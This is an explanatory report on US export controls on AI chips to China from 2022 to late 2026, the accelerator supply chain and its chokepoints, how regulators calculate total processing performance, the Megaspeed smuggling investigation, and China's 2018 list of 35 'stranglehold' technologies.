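# China's state funding of chokepoint technologies and the durability of US AI chip export controls

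## Chokepoint technologies and the supply chain for AI chips

A chokepoint technology is a product or process for which a country depends on one or a few foreign suppliers who could cut off its supply. Chinese sources call this dependence a "stranglehold" (卡脖子). China's most prominent case is the AI accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models, along with the software, machines and memory needed to make it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted Chinese purchases of the best accelerators and the tools that make them through export controls, which require a government licence to sell or transfer listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. The Chinese state pays for research, factories and guaranteed demand to replace the foreign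 suppliers.

Chinese concern about chokepoint technologies predates the US export controls on AI chips. In September 2020, President Xi Jinping told a meeting of scientists that China relied on imports for some critical devices, components and raw materials. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quotes the remark in its study of a 2018 Chinese newspaper series on chokepoints. In the most acute cases in that series, one or a few companies in the United States or other like-minded democracies dominated the supply.

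### What makes a chokepoint last

A cut-off is possible when there are few suppliers. A few officials can agree on a ban if there are three sellers in two allied countries, but if there are thirty in fifteen countries, somebody will always sell. Even with few suppliers, a determined buyer could soon make the product itself if it were easy to copy, so how long a ban stays effective depends mostly on factors other than the number of suppliers.

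Chipmaking depends on know-how that patents and manuals only partly record. A chip factory runs a silicon wafer through many hundreds of steps, and engineers learn which settings make those steps work together through trial and error, ruining wafers along the way. A factory that owns its machines may therefore still need the people who built them. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that China's most advanced chip factories depend on foreign toolmakers for servicing and spare parts, without which the installed machines would degrade and eventually fail.

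Chipmakers must also qualify a new tool or chemical, which means testing it before they use it to make chips for sale. This can take many months, because one bad batch of a chemical may spoil wafers worth far more than the substitute saves. Individual Chinese firms therefore have good reason to keep buying abroad even while Beijing urges them to switch. CSET found that many Chinese companies, some of them state-owned, preferred trusted foreign suppliers because they doubted the quality of domestic goods, and that university breakthroughs often never reached the market. This makes it hard for domestic suppliers to improve, because they need orders from demanding customers to become good enough to win those orders.

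Finally, a rival to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, would also have to reproduce the work of Zeiss, the German firm that supplies ASML's mirrors. This interdependence also limits what Washington can do alone. Goujon and colleagues stress that American dominance in AI chips rests on foreign manufacturers and on single-source makers of equipment and materials across Asia and Europe. The controls on tools therefore need the cooperation of those countries' governments or pressure on them. China has its own chokepoints that it could use to retaliate, including tungsten, molybdenum and the rare-earth magnets inside chipmaking machines.

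### One accelerator, from design to data centre

Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is no longer the fastest AI chip, but it is still a common unit for measuring computing power, and its supply chain is typical. Nvidia, a California company, designs the chip but owns no factory that could make it.

Making an AI chip begins with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns an engineer's description of a circuit into a layout of tens of billions of transistors and checks that layout against the factory's rules. The dominant suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the largely American software arm of a German group. Factories prepare their design rules for these companies' programs, so a designer who loses access to the software also loses the easiest way to get a chip manufactured.

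The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC in Taiwan makes the H100 and nearly all other leading accelerators. Samsung in South Korea is the main alternative at the leading edge, and SMIC is China's largest foundry. Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, in nanometres. The number once corresponded roughly to a length on the transistor but is now only a label. A smaller number means denser circuits, which usually means more computing for the same area and electricity. The H100 is made on a node in TSMC's 5 nm family. SMIC and Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the Ascend accelerators, have built some capacity at 7 nm, but Goujon and colleagues estimate that TSMC's capacity at nodes below 7 nm is more than 11 times as large. They add that TSMC and Samsung are already moving most of their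 capacity to 2 nm and below.

How many good chips come out of that capacity depends on yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Accelerators are unusually exposed here because they are so big. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall at random on the wafer and a chip survives only if none lands on it:

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. The H100's silicon measures about 8.1 square centimetres. With one defect per ten square centimetres, an assumed but reasonable figure for a mature process, about 44% of such chips would come out perfect. With three times as many defects the share drops to about 9%. A foundry that lags somewhat in cleanliness and control can thus lag enormously in output of large chips.

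Designers reduce the losses from manufacturing defects by including spare cores. The full design behind the H100 has 18,432 basic arithmetic cores, but the products on sale use only 16,896 or 14,592 of them (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Nvidia can therefore switch off faulty cores and still sell the chip. Making chips smaller also reduces these losses. Nvidia's later Blackwell accelerators join two pieces of silicon, partly because a single piece had nearly reached the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once.

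Lithography uses light to print the circuit pattern on the wafer. For the finest layers, the leading foundries use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. ASML also leads in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where Nikon of Japan is its remaining rival for the demanding layers. Between exposures, other tools deposit films a few atoms thick, etch them away and inspect the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of these tools. Japanese firms also supply most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. In China, foreign toolmakers still hold roughly three quarters of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to Goujon and colleagues, though local firms are growing much faster.

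The logic chip made by this process needs memory that can keep up with it to be useful for AI. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the accelerator, with thousands of connections to carry data in parallel. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it has to do nearly 300 operations on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Many AI workloads, especially text generation, do fewer operations per byte, so faster memory helps them more than faster arithmetic. Only three companies supply HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, hold roughly 85% of the market, and Micron of the United States has the rest.

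The last step is packaging, which mounts the logic chip and the memory stacks side by side on a base of fine wiring. Chinese companies are strong in ordinary packaging, but leading accelerators require much more demanding packaging, which TSMC also dominates.

A Chinese substitute for the H100 therefore needs replacements for companies in at least five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The replacements need not be as good as the originals, because a chipmaker can compensate for an older node with more silicon and more electricity. Goujon and colleagues calculate that Huawei's flagship server system uses about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power. China has electricity to spare. But a chipmaker cannot compensate for a missing input, such as memory, by making more logic chips.

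### Total processing performance

US regulators need a single number to decide which chips are too fast to sell freely. The one they use is total processing performance (TPP), and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the official definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, a step that AI models repeat over and over. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a chip contains several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs, and if it works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting score counts.

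For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. An asterisk matters here. A footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet explains that the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, and that the speed without it is half as high. The regulation uses the speed without the shortcut, so the right input is about 989 trillion. Datasheets already count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, which means that the factor of 2 is inside the 989 and must not go in again:

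TPP of an H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but its score is the same. Speed is multiplied by bit length so that manufacturers can't change the score just by quoting speeds for smaller numbers. The H100's score is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800.

TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory, and the ratio of 300 operations per byte suggests that this is a serious omission. BIS has partly made up for it with separate limits on memory. TPP also describes only one chip, whereas the controls ultimately aim to limit a country's total computing power.

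### A gap in computing power, and how it could erode

The controls are intended to maintain a gap between American and Chinese computing power. They cannot cut China off entirely, since it can buy weaker chips and make some of its own. In January 2026, BIS opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100 with more and faster memory. Its rule in the Federal Register (2026) attached conditions meant to ensure that the buyer country's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Dohmen (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argues that controls alone delay China's progress but don't prevent it, so they succeed only if American firms have advanced further by the time China reaches today's level.

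The compute gap is the ratio of AI computing power available in the United States to that available to Chinese firms. Goujon and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States held 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. This is a decent first approximation, but it is based on where the machines are located, so it excludes any capacity Chinese firms rent abroad.

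Durability is a related but separate measure of how long, and how strongly, the controls keep China's AI computing power below what it would otherwise be. Measuring it requires a comparison with a China that could buy chips freely, which nobody can observe. American companies spent about ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2025, by Goujon and colleagues' count. Some of that gap would surely exist without the controls, and some exists because the controls stop Chinese firms from buying chips they would otherwise buy. A wide gap is therefore weak evidence that the controls are working, and the gap could widen even as the controls become less effective.

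Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap will last long, citing Britain's failed attempt to keep textile machinery from its rivals during the industrial revolution. The comparison is instructive but probably too pessimistic about chips, because a skilled mechanic who emigrated could remember how most of a spinning mill worked, whereas no single engineer knows how to build an EUV machine. Still, the controls could become less effective in four ways, only one of which requires China to rebuild the supply chain.

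To produce AI accelerators domestically, China needs logic chips, memory and packaging, and the scarcest of these limits how many it can finish. Goujon and colleagues expect memory to be the tighter limit once stockpiles of foreign HBM run out, even if Chinese logic output grows as fast as optimists hope. Progress at one step may therefore add very little computing power until another step catches up, when computing power may jump.

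Chinese firms can get foreign computing power without a licence by smuggling chips or by renting computing power in data centres abroad, which is known as remote access. Remote access is harder to classify as evasion because for several years it seemed legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips while companies based in China, unable to buy the best chips, apparently remained free to rent time on them. BIS (2026) issued a rule against this in November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s by the calculation above.

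Washington can also loosen the controls itself, which is the fastest route. Before the H200 decision, the best Nvidia chip on the American market had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one that Nvidia could export to China. Permission to sell the H200 cut the ratio to 3.54, by Del Sozzo and colleagues' calculation, without any advance in Chinese chipmaking. The ratio compares only the best chips available, and the permission adds to China's total computing power only when licensed chips arrive. The January rule capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

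The remaining route is AI progress that needs less computing, which would make the compute gap matter less without narrowing it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a competitive model on a few thousand H800s by redesigning its software around the slower connections between chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy an earlier rule. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months on the Epoch AI index that Goujon and colleagues use, a smaller lag than a five-to-one compute gap might suggest. But American laboratories can also adopt published efficiency techniques and run them on more machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that computing power was still the main thing separating China from the United States, and that the lack of it also held back talent and applications.

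Chinese state funding directly supports domestic production by paying for factories, the development of chipmaking tools, and memory production lines. Evasion of the export controls, US licensing decisions and gains in AI efficiency mostly depend on people whom a chip fund does not pay.

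## The US controls from October 2022 to November 2026

Washington has revised the controls almost every year since 2022. Most revisions responded to workarounds, often legal, that Chinese buyers or their suppliers had used under the previous version. How long the controls last therefore depends partly on how quickly BIS notices a workaround and how much of it a new rule can stop.

### Chips, tools and memory, 2022 to 2024

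Before October 2022 the United States relied mainly on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations to which nobody may sell listed goods without a licence. The list included Huawei and SMIC, but Chinese companies that were not on it could still buy the best accelerators and most chipmaking tools.

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered all of China. Exporters now needed a licence to send China chips that did arithmetic very fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. They also needed one for tools going to Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or the denser kinds of memory. The rule also restricted "US persons", meaning American companies, and American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work. A US person, such as an American engineer servicing a California toolmaker's machines in Wuhan, now needed a licence to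 help an advanced Chinese factory, even if no American product changed hands.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions. Nvidia kept its chips' computing speed the same, slowed their connections to other chips to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. An H800 is as fast as an H100 by the TPP formula.

BIS dropped the test of connection speed a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and added a measure called performance density:

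performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a die area of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19. The density test is meant to stop buyers from building a large accelerator out of small ones that each stay below 4,800. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, that stayed within the new limits and kept very fast memory.

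The October 2023 package also barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China. BIS put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, 13 entities in all. Foundries that made chips for them then needed a licence to deliver, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Without that requirement, a Chinese designer with no factory could have had a foundry in Taiwan make a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

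Before December 2024, Chinese designers could buy HBM from South Korea and put it beside their own logic chips, because no American rule covered memory stacks sold separately. That month, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) required a licence for them. The requirement covers sales from South Korea to China because a foreign direct product rule applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. It did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so H20s sold to China still included HBM.

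The same package added controls on about two dozen kinds of chipmaking tools and put about 140 organisations on the Entity List. Earlier rules did not always cover shipments from toolmakers' plants in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. A new foreign direct product rule covered them, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. BIS also rewrote its definition of an advanced chip and gave exporters eight new "red flags", or warning signs to resolve before shipping, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A new exception still allowed less advanced factories to get some equipment.

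### The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

By the end of 2024, most of the remaining gaps in the controls were outside China, including at the foundries. TSMC had made chips for a little-known Chinese designer, and some of them turned up in Huawei accelerators. In January 2025 BIS responded with due-diligence requirements for foundries and packaging companies. They must now presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a restricted data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip is too simple to be restricted.

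The other gap was that chips could pass through many different countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing to most of the world. Close allies got broad exceptions, and most other countries got a ceiling on how many chips they could import. A ceiling gives a country a reason to prevent diversion, because every chip that leaks to China uses up part of an allowance that local companies want. Small orders needed no licence, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also introduced a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

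Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner governments, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The administration promised a replacement, but for the next eighteen months exporters had only guidance to scrutinise foreign data centres above 10 megawatts more closely.

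### The affiliates rule and the rare-earth truce

Because the Entity List names companies one by one, a listed company's subsidiary, as a separate legal person, could buy what its parent could not. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Their stakes are added together, so 30% held by one listed company and 20% by another are enough. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out that a listed company could still control a firm through board seats and stay outside the rule by holding a smaller stake. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

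Ten days later China announced its broadest controls yet on rare-earth metals. The new rules borrowed the American method of controlling goods made abroad. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and Beijing would review any use in making chips at 14 nm and below case by case. The two governments were also fighting over tariffs and port fees, so the Affiliates Rule was probably not the only cause of the new controls.

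Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). China's earlier licensing system for seven rare earths, introduced in April 2025, stayed in force.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule began on 10 November 2025 and was to last a year. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce, and on 9 November, a day before the rule would have returned, BIS published the matching extension. The rule is now suspended through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS has not changed the rule's text and that its requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026)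 reports that Beijing also acted on 9 November, extending for two months its suspension of measures against 16 American entities on its export control list and 11 on its list of "untrustworthy" entities.

The bargain probably matters more than the rule for the durability of the controls. China got a US control suspended by restricting a chokepoint of its own, which it could do without being any closer to making an H100. The US will face the same threat if it later tightens the controls.

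### Smuggling, rented computing and the Megaspeed case

Some evidence of smuggling is public and specific. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the US Justice and Commerce Departments counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. A charge does not prove that smuggling occurred. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) uses procurement records, which are good evidence that chips reached the buyers but weaker evidence of who broke the law on the way.

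Dollar values of smuggled chips can be converted into rough chip counts by assuming that an H100-class accelerator costs about $35,000 with its share of the server, though smuggled chips may cost more. At that price, $1 billion buys roughly 29,000 chips. US authorities accuse a man arrested in California of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, or perhaps 8,600. An investigation in October 2025 claimed that a Singapore company, Megaspeed, had helped move about $2 billion worth into China, or some 57,000. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* gives both dollar figures. Adding such cases up would not give a national total, because the alleged amounts may be too high and successful smugglers leave no court record.

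Renting computing capacity to Chinese companies is different from smuggling chips into China, though accounts of Megaspeed often conflate the two. The company bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold high-end computing capacity to Chinese companies, according to New York Times reporters Buckley and Barnes. This appeared to be legal at the time if the chips stayed in data centres outside China, but re-exporting them to China would have been illegal. Chinese demand for rented computing has also led to new construction. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a New York Times report about a Malaysian data centre, due to open in 2027, with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers meant for a Chinese technology giant.

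The official record on Megaspeed is fairly limited. In November 2026 the two US departments stated that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring found signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang in their statement.

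NDTV Profit's *'Probe Began In 2024'* reports that Singapore's police found too little evidence to charge Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They did warn her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that understated her involvement, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed says that it complies with all laws and that Huang left in August 2025.

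The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission to ship. If Nvidia is right, some of the supply that looks like evasion had official approval. The newspaper also reported that Megaspeed might be aiding, through its customer and financial backer Alibaba, a laboratory with links to China's military. Alibaba says any suggestion that it provides services to the military is groundless.

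The most serious allegation concerns the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Current and former officials from Asia, the United States and Europe told Buckley and Barnes that the ministry has run a campaign to obtain advanced chips for at least two years. They said a working team that reports directly to the minister, Chen Yixin, helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips and gathers intelligence on the supply chain. US officials also allege that the ministry was working with Alice Huang to spy on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with whom they say she was having an affair. China calls the espionage claims "pure fabrication", and Alice Huang did not respond to the reporters' requests for comment.

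All these officials spoke anonymously, but readers can check what Chinese leaders have published. In January 2026 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's council of senior officials, to adopt "extraordinary measures" for core technologies. In April Chen wrote in a party journal about deepening the "struggle against blockades" and about technologies that China cannot get "by asking, buying or pleading". These statements make it hard to doubt that the ministry has taken on chokepoint technologies as a mission. But the quoted passages do not mention smuggling, and a minister who wanted his officers to protect domestic laboratories could have written the same words. The smuggling claim is plausible but so far unproven. Officials from several governments agree on it, which gives it some weight, though these governments share intelligence and may be repeating one another.

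### The interim final rule of November 2026

BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, before public comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. If so, BIS, which must enforce the rule, may support it less than the Treasury and the Council do.

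The central provision requires a licence for chips going to certain data centres anywhere outside the United States. It applies if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The same rule covers companies from Macau and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

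Newer hardware reaches the limit with fewer chips, at 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. A buyer would reach it with the fifth of Nvidia's 72-chip racks of B200s, or the fourth of B300s. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence, and well below the few thousand H800s that DeepSeek reportedly used to train its model. Including cooling and the rest of the servers, 760 H100s need about one megawatt, a tenth of the size at which the 2025 guidance had suggested a closer look.

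The total covers all such customers at one site, or at several sites linked closely enough to work as one. A Chinese company might therefore still rent a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data during training, but it could work well enough for answering users' questions with a trained model.

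"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and suppliers can't protect themselves by not asking. They must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses or can't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A licence is also needed when a middleman uses the computing power to train models for a Chinese company or to supply them to one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

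The requirement also applies to chips that exporters have already delivered. An operator who starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence for the change, even if somebody else imported the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule's stated penalty for continuing without one is "future export restrictions", which should worry any operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

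Chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of their use, because BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion there. BIS can add countries to this list. Commerce also reserves the right to respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations if governments tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

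The foundry provisions address Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. The attestations that a finished chip is too simple to be restricted no longer help if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, one of the five added countries or various others that already faced restrictions. BIS must generally have approved or authorised such a designer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains that a further clause requires a licence for restricted advanced chips made for any designer without that status, wherever the chips are sent. A Chinese designer can no longer avoid the rule by having its chips delivered to Malaysia, for example.

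The rule has three notable exemptions. First, computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, needs no data-centre licence if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify, but the same accelerators can run both, so BIS will depend heavily on what operators report. Second, companies with an American headquarters or parent don't need the five-country licence if their suppliers file monthly reports, but the data-centre licence has no such exception for American operators. Third, the rule doesn't cover Chinese companies that rent chips in the United States, because those chips have never been exported.

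In the same document, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers, the import ceilings and the control on model weights. The worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remains, so an accelerator made in Taiwan is still subject to American licensing.

It is unclear whether the new rule would survive a court challenge. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services but has not become law. Yet BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already required a licence to ship chips to a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's computing power, and it urges companies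 that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments contestable. The licence requirement for new shipments looks safer, because BIS has always regulated exports of goods. The requirement that existing data centres apply for permission to keep serving their customers looks more vulnerable, and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that this permission would lift.

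China's commerce ministry objected on 17 November and promised countermeasures "if the US persists", days before Xi was to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. It did not specify them, but the truce holding back China's rare-earth restrictions expires on 10 January 2027, five weeks before foreign data centres must have their licences. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that Beijing had been bracing for tougher rules since Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned from Nvidia earlier in November. National Law Review later referred to his reinstatement.

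## The list of 35 technologies and the research programmes that target them

*Science and Technology Daily*, the official newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, ran 35 articles between April and July 2018, each about a technology that Chinese industry had to import. The series ended more than four years before the October 2022 rule. The first article, on 19 April, was about lithography machines. The second, a day later, was about chips, because Washington had just cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that relied completely on American and British chips.

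In September 2020, the month of Xi's remark about imports, the education ministry posted a summary of the series on its website under the title *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies*. Commentators still use the 35 items to measure China's progress. This is an odd use of the list, since reporters chose the items and set no targets or deadlines for them.

### The 35 items

CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* gives the items in the order of publication. Grouped by field, they are:

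| Field | Items |
|---|---|
| Chips | lithography machines; microchips; radio-frequency components for phones; EDA software; photoresists; microspheres; ultra-precision polishing |
| Other electronics and software | operating systems; database systems; capacitors and resistors; vacuum evaporators for displays; indium tin oxide targets for displays |
| Aerospace | engine nacelles (housings); airworthiness standards; landing-gear steel; aircraft design software; epoxy for carbon fibre; stainless steel for rocket engines |
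| Heavy machinery | gas turbines; main bearings for tunnel-boring machines; piston pumps; milling cutters for rails; bearing steel; diesel fuel injection |
| Vehicles and robots | LiDAR (laser sensors for self-driving cars); fuel-cell materials; battery separators; touch sensors; robot control algorithms |
| Laboratories and medicine | transmission electron microscopes; scanning electron microscopes; reagents for iCLIP, a method of mapping RNA; parts for medical scanners |
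| Underwater work | connectors; power sources for welding |

Seven of the 35 technologies concern chips, though microspheres (tiny uniform beads) and polishing have other uses too. The list is a poor guide to what an AI accelerator needs. It omits high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and the tools that deposit and etch films, and the article on microchips dealt mostly with ordinary processors and the optical chips that ZTE bought. Omitting high-bandwidth memory was understandable in 2018, but China could master all 35 technologies as the newspaper described them and still be unable to make parts of an H100.

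### Why Chinese firms bought abroad

CSET's appendix, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, summarises what engineers, executives and scholars told reporters. Many of their explanations are commercial. Underwater connectors that can join in seawater cost $30,000 to $120,000 a pair, and an oil company told one Chinese manufacturer that oil companies "wouldn't dare to use" domestic ones because a failure would cost so much. Banks, telecoms operators and power companies would not consider Chinese database software. Some robotics companies preferred secondhand foreign robots to new Chinese ones.

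Buyers often had good reason to choose foreign parts. Chinese high-pressure pumps failed after one or two months, while foreign ones lasted one or two years. Wu Yeqing, an electrical engineer, said that Chinese capacitors already met military requirements, and that the gap with Japan was in cheap consumer parts. Phone makers bought from Japan because they needed huge batches of capacitors that all behaved the same.

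Weak sales then kept domestic products from improving. Chinese EDA companies had fewer users than Cadence or Synopsys and so received less feedback on what to fix. Foreign competitors could also cut their prices, and the newspaper blamed them for a 90% fall in the price of indium tin oxide targets, which are used to make screens. That fall caused heavy losses at more than 20 Chinese producers and drove some out of business.

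University research did little to change this pattern. Southeast University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had worked on force sensors for robots since 1987 under a state programme. Their sensors came close to the world's best on one measure of error, but accuracy in motion still needed improvement, and Chinese sensors of this kind cost more than an American company's. Often only the unit that wrote an aircraft design program could understand it. Yao Weixing, an aircraft designer who had written such software, wanted universities to change their annual evaluations, which penalised anyone whose program took several years to finish.

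Xia Gang, an engineer at a Chinese information-security institute, worried that during a short ban on EDA sales, Chinese users would find pirated copies and wait for the ban to end. He predicted that a ban lasting decades would force China to "stand on its own feet". If he is right, the expected length of a ban matters as much as its scope, and Washington's habit of suspending and loosening its export controls gives Chinese buyers some reason to wait.

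Other forecasts in the series have proved less accurate. Hu Weiwu, who was responsible for China's Loongson processors, thought that by 2025 the country might have a chip ecosystem that could compete with Intel and Microsoft's. *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still lists lagging chip processes, a shortage of domestic core components and foreign control of high-end software as weaknesses.

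### The emergency project of 2019

On 24 April 2019 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a major funder of basic research, called for applications to study the chokepoint problem. The money came from an emergency programme that gives party and government leaders quick advice on urgent questions, so it paid for policy research rather than technology development. Laha (2023), in *Chokepoint Consortium*, writes that the grant went to six lead scholars of innovation, who managed dozens of researchers and had a year to finish. One general project received 250,000 yuan, and five narrower ones received 160,000. If each of the five received that sum, the total was 1.05 million yuan, or about $145,000, roughly the price of four H100-class accelerators.

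Less than a month after the call, Washington put Huawei on the Entity List.

Chen Jin of Tsinghua University led the general project. He and a co-author argued that China's way of organising research could not solve the problem because government departments coordinated poorly. They wanted an early-warning system for threats to China's technology and a higher-level body to make the decisions. Zhang Zhihe of Shaanxi Normal University worked on chips and kept in close contact with YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker. He proposed identifying chokepoints by combining patent data with structured surveys of experts, as forecasters in Japan and the United States do.

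According to a summary on his university's website, eight senior officials appraised the reports, and one confidential report went to Vice Premier Liu He. This does not show that the scholars changed policy. Laha thinks Beijing was probably already considering many of their ideas. The timing supports him, because two months before the call, the education ministry had already announced one of those ideas, a set of research platforms to bring scattered specialists together on a single task.

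### Who steers the research money

In 2023 the Communist Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which is close to the body that Chen wanted. It stands above both the science ministry and the Natural Science Foundation, according to the Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025). The commission sets priorities and writes the national plans. The ministry carries them out, directing government funds to key areas and building the systems that evaluate results. Provinces and cities have set up matching commissions to apply Beijing's priorities to local programmes.

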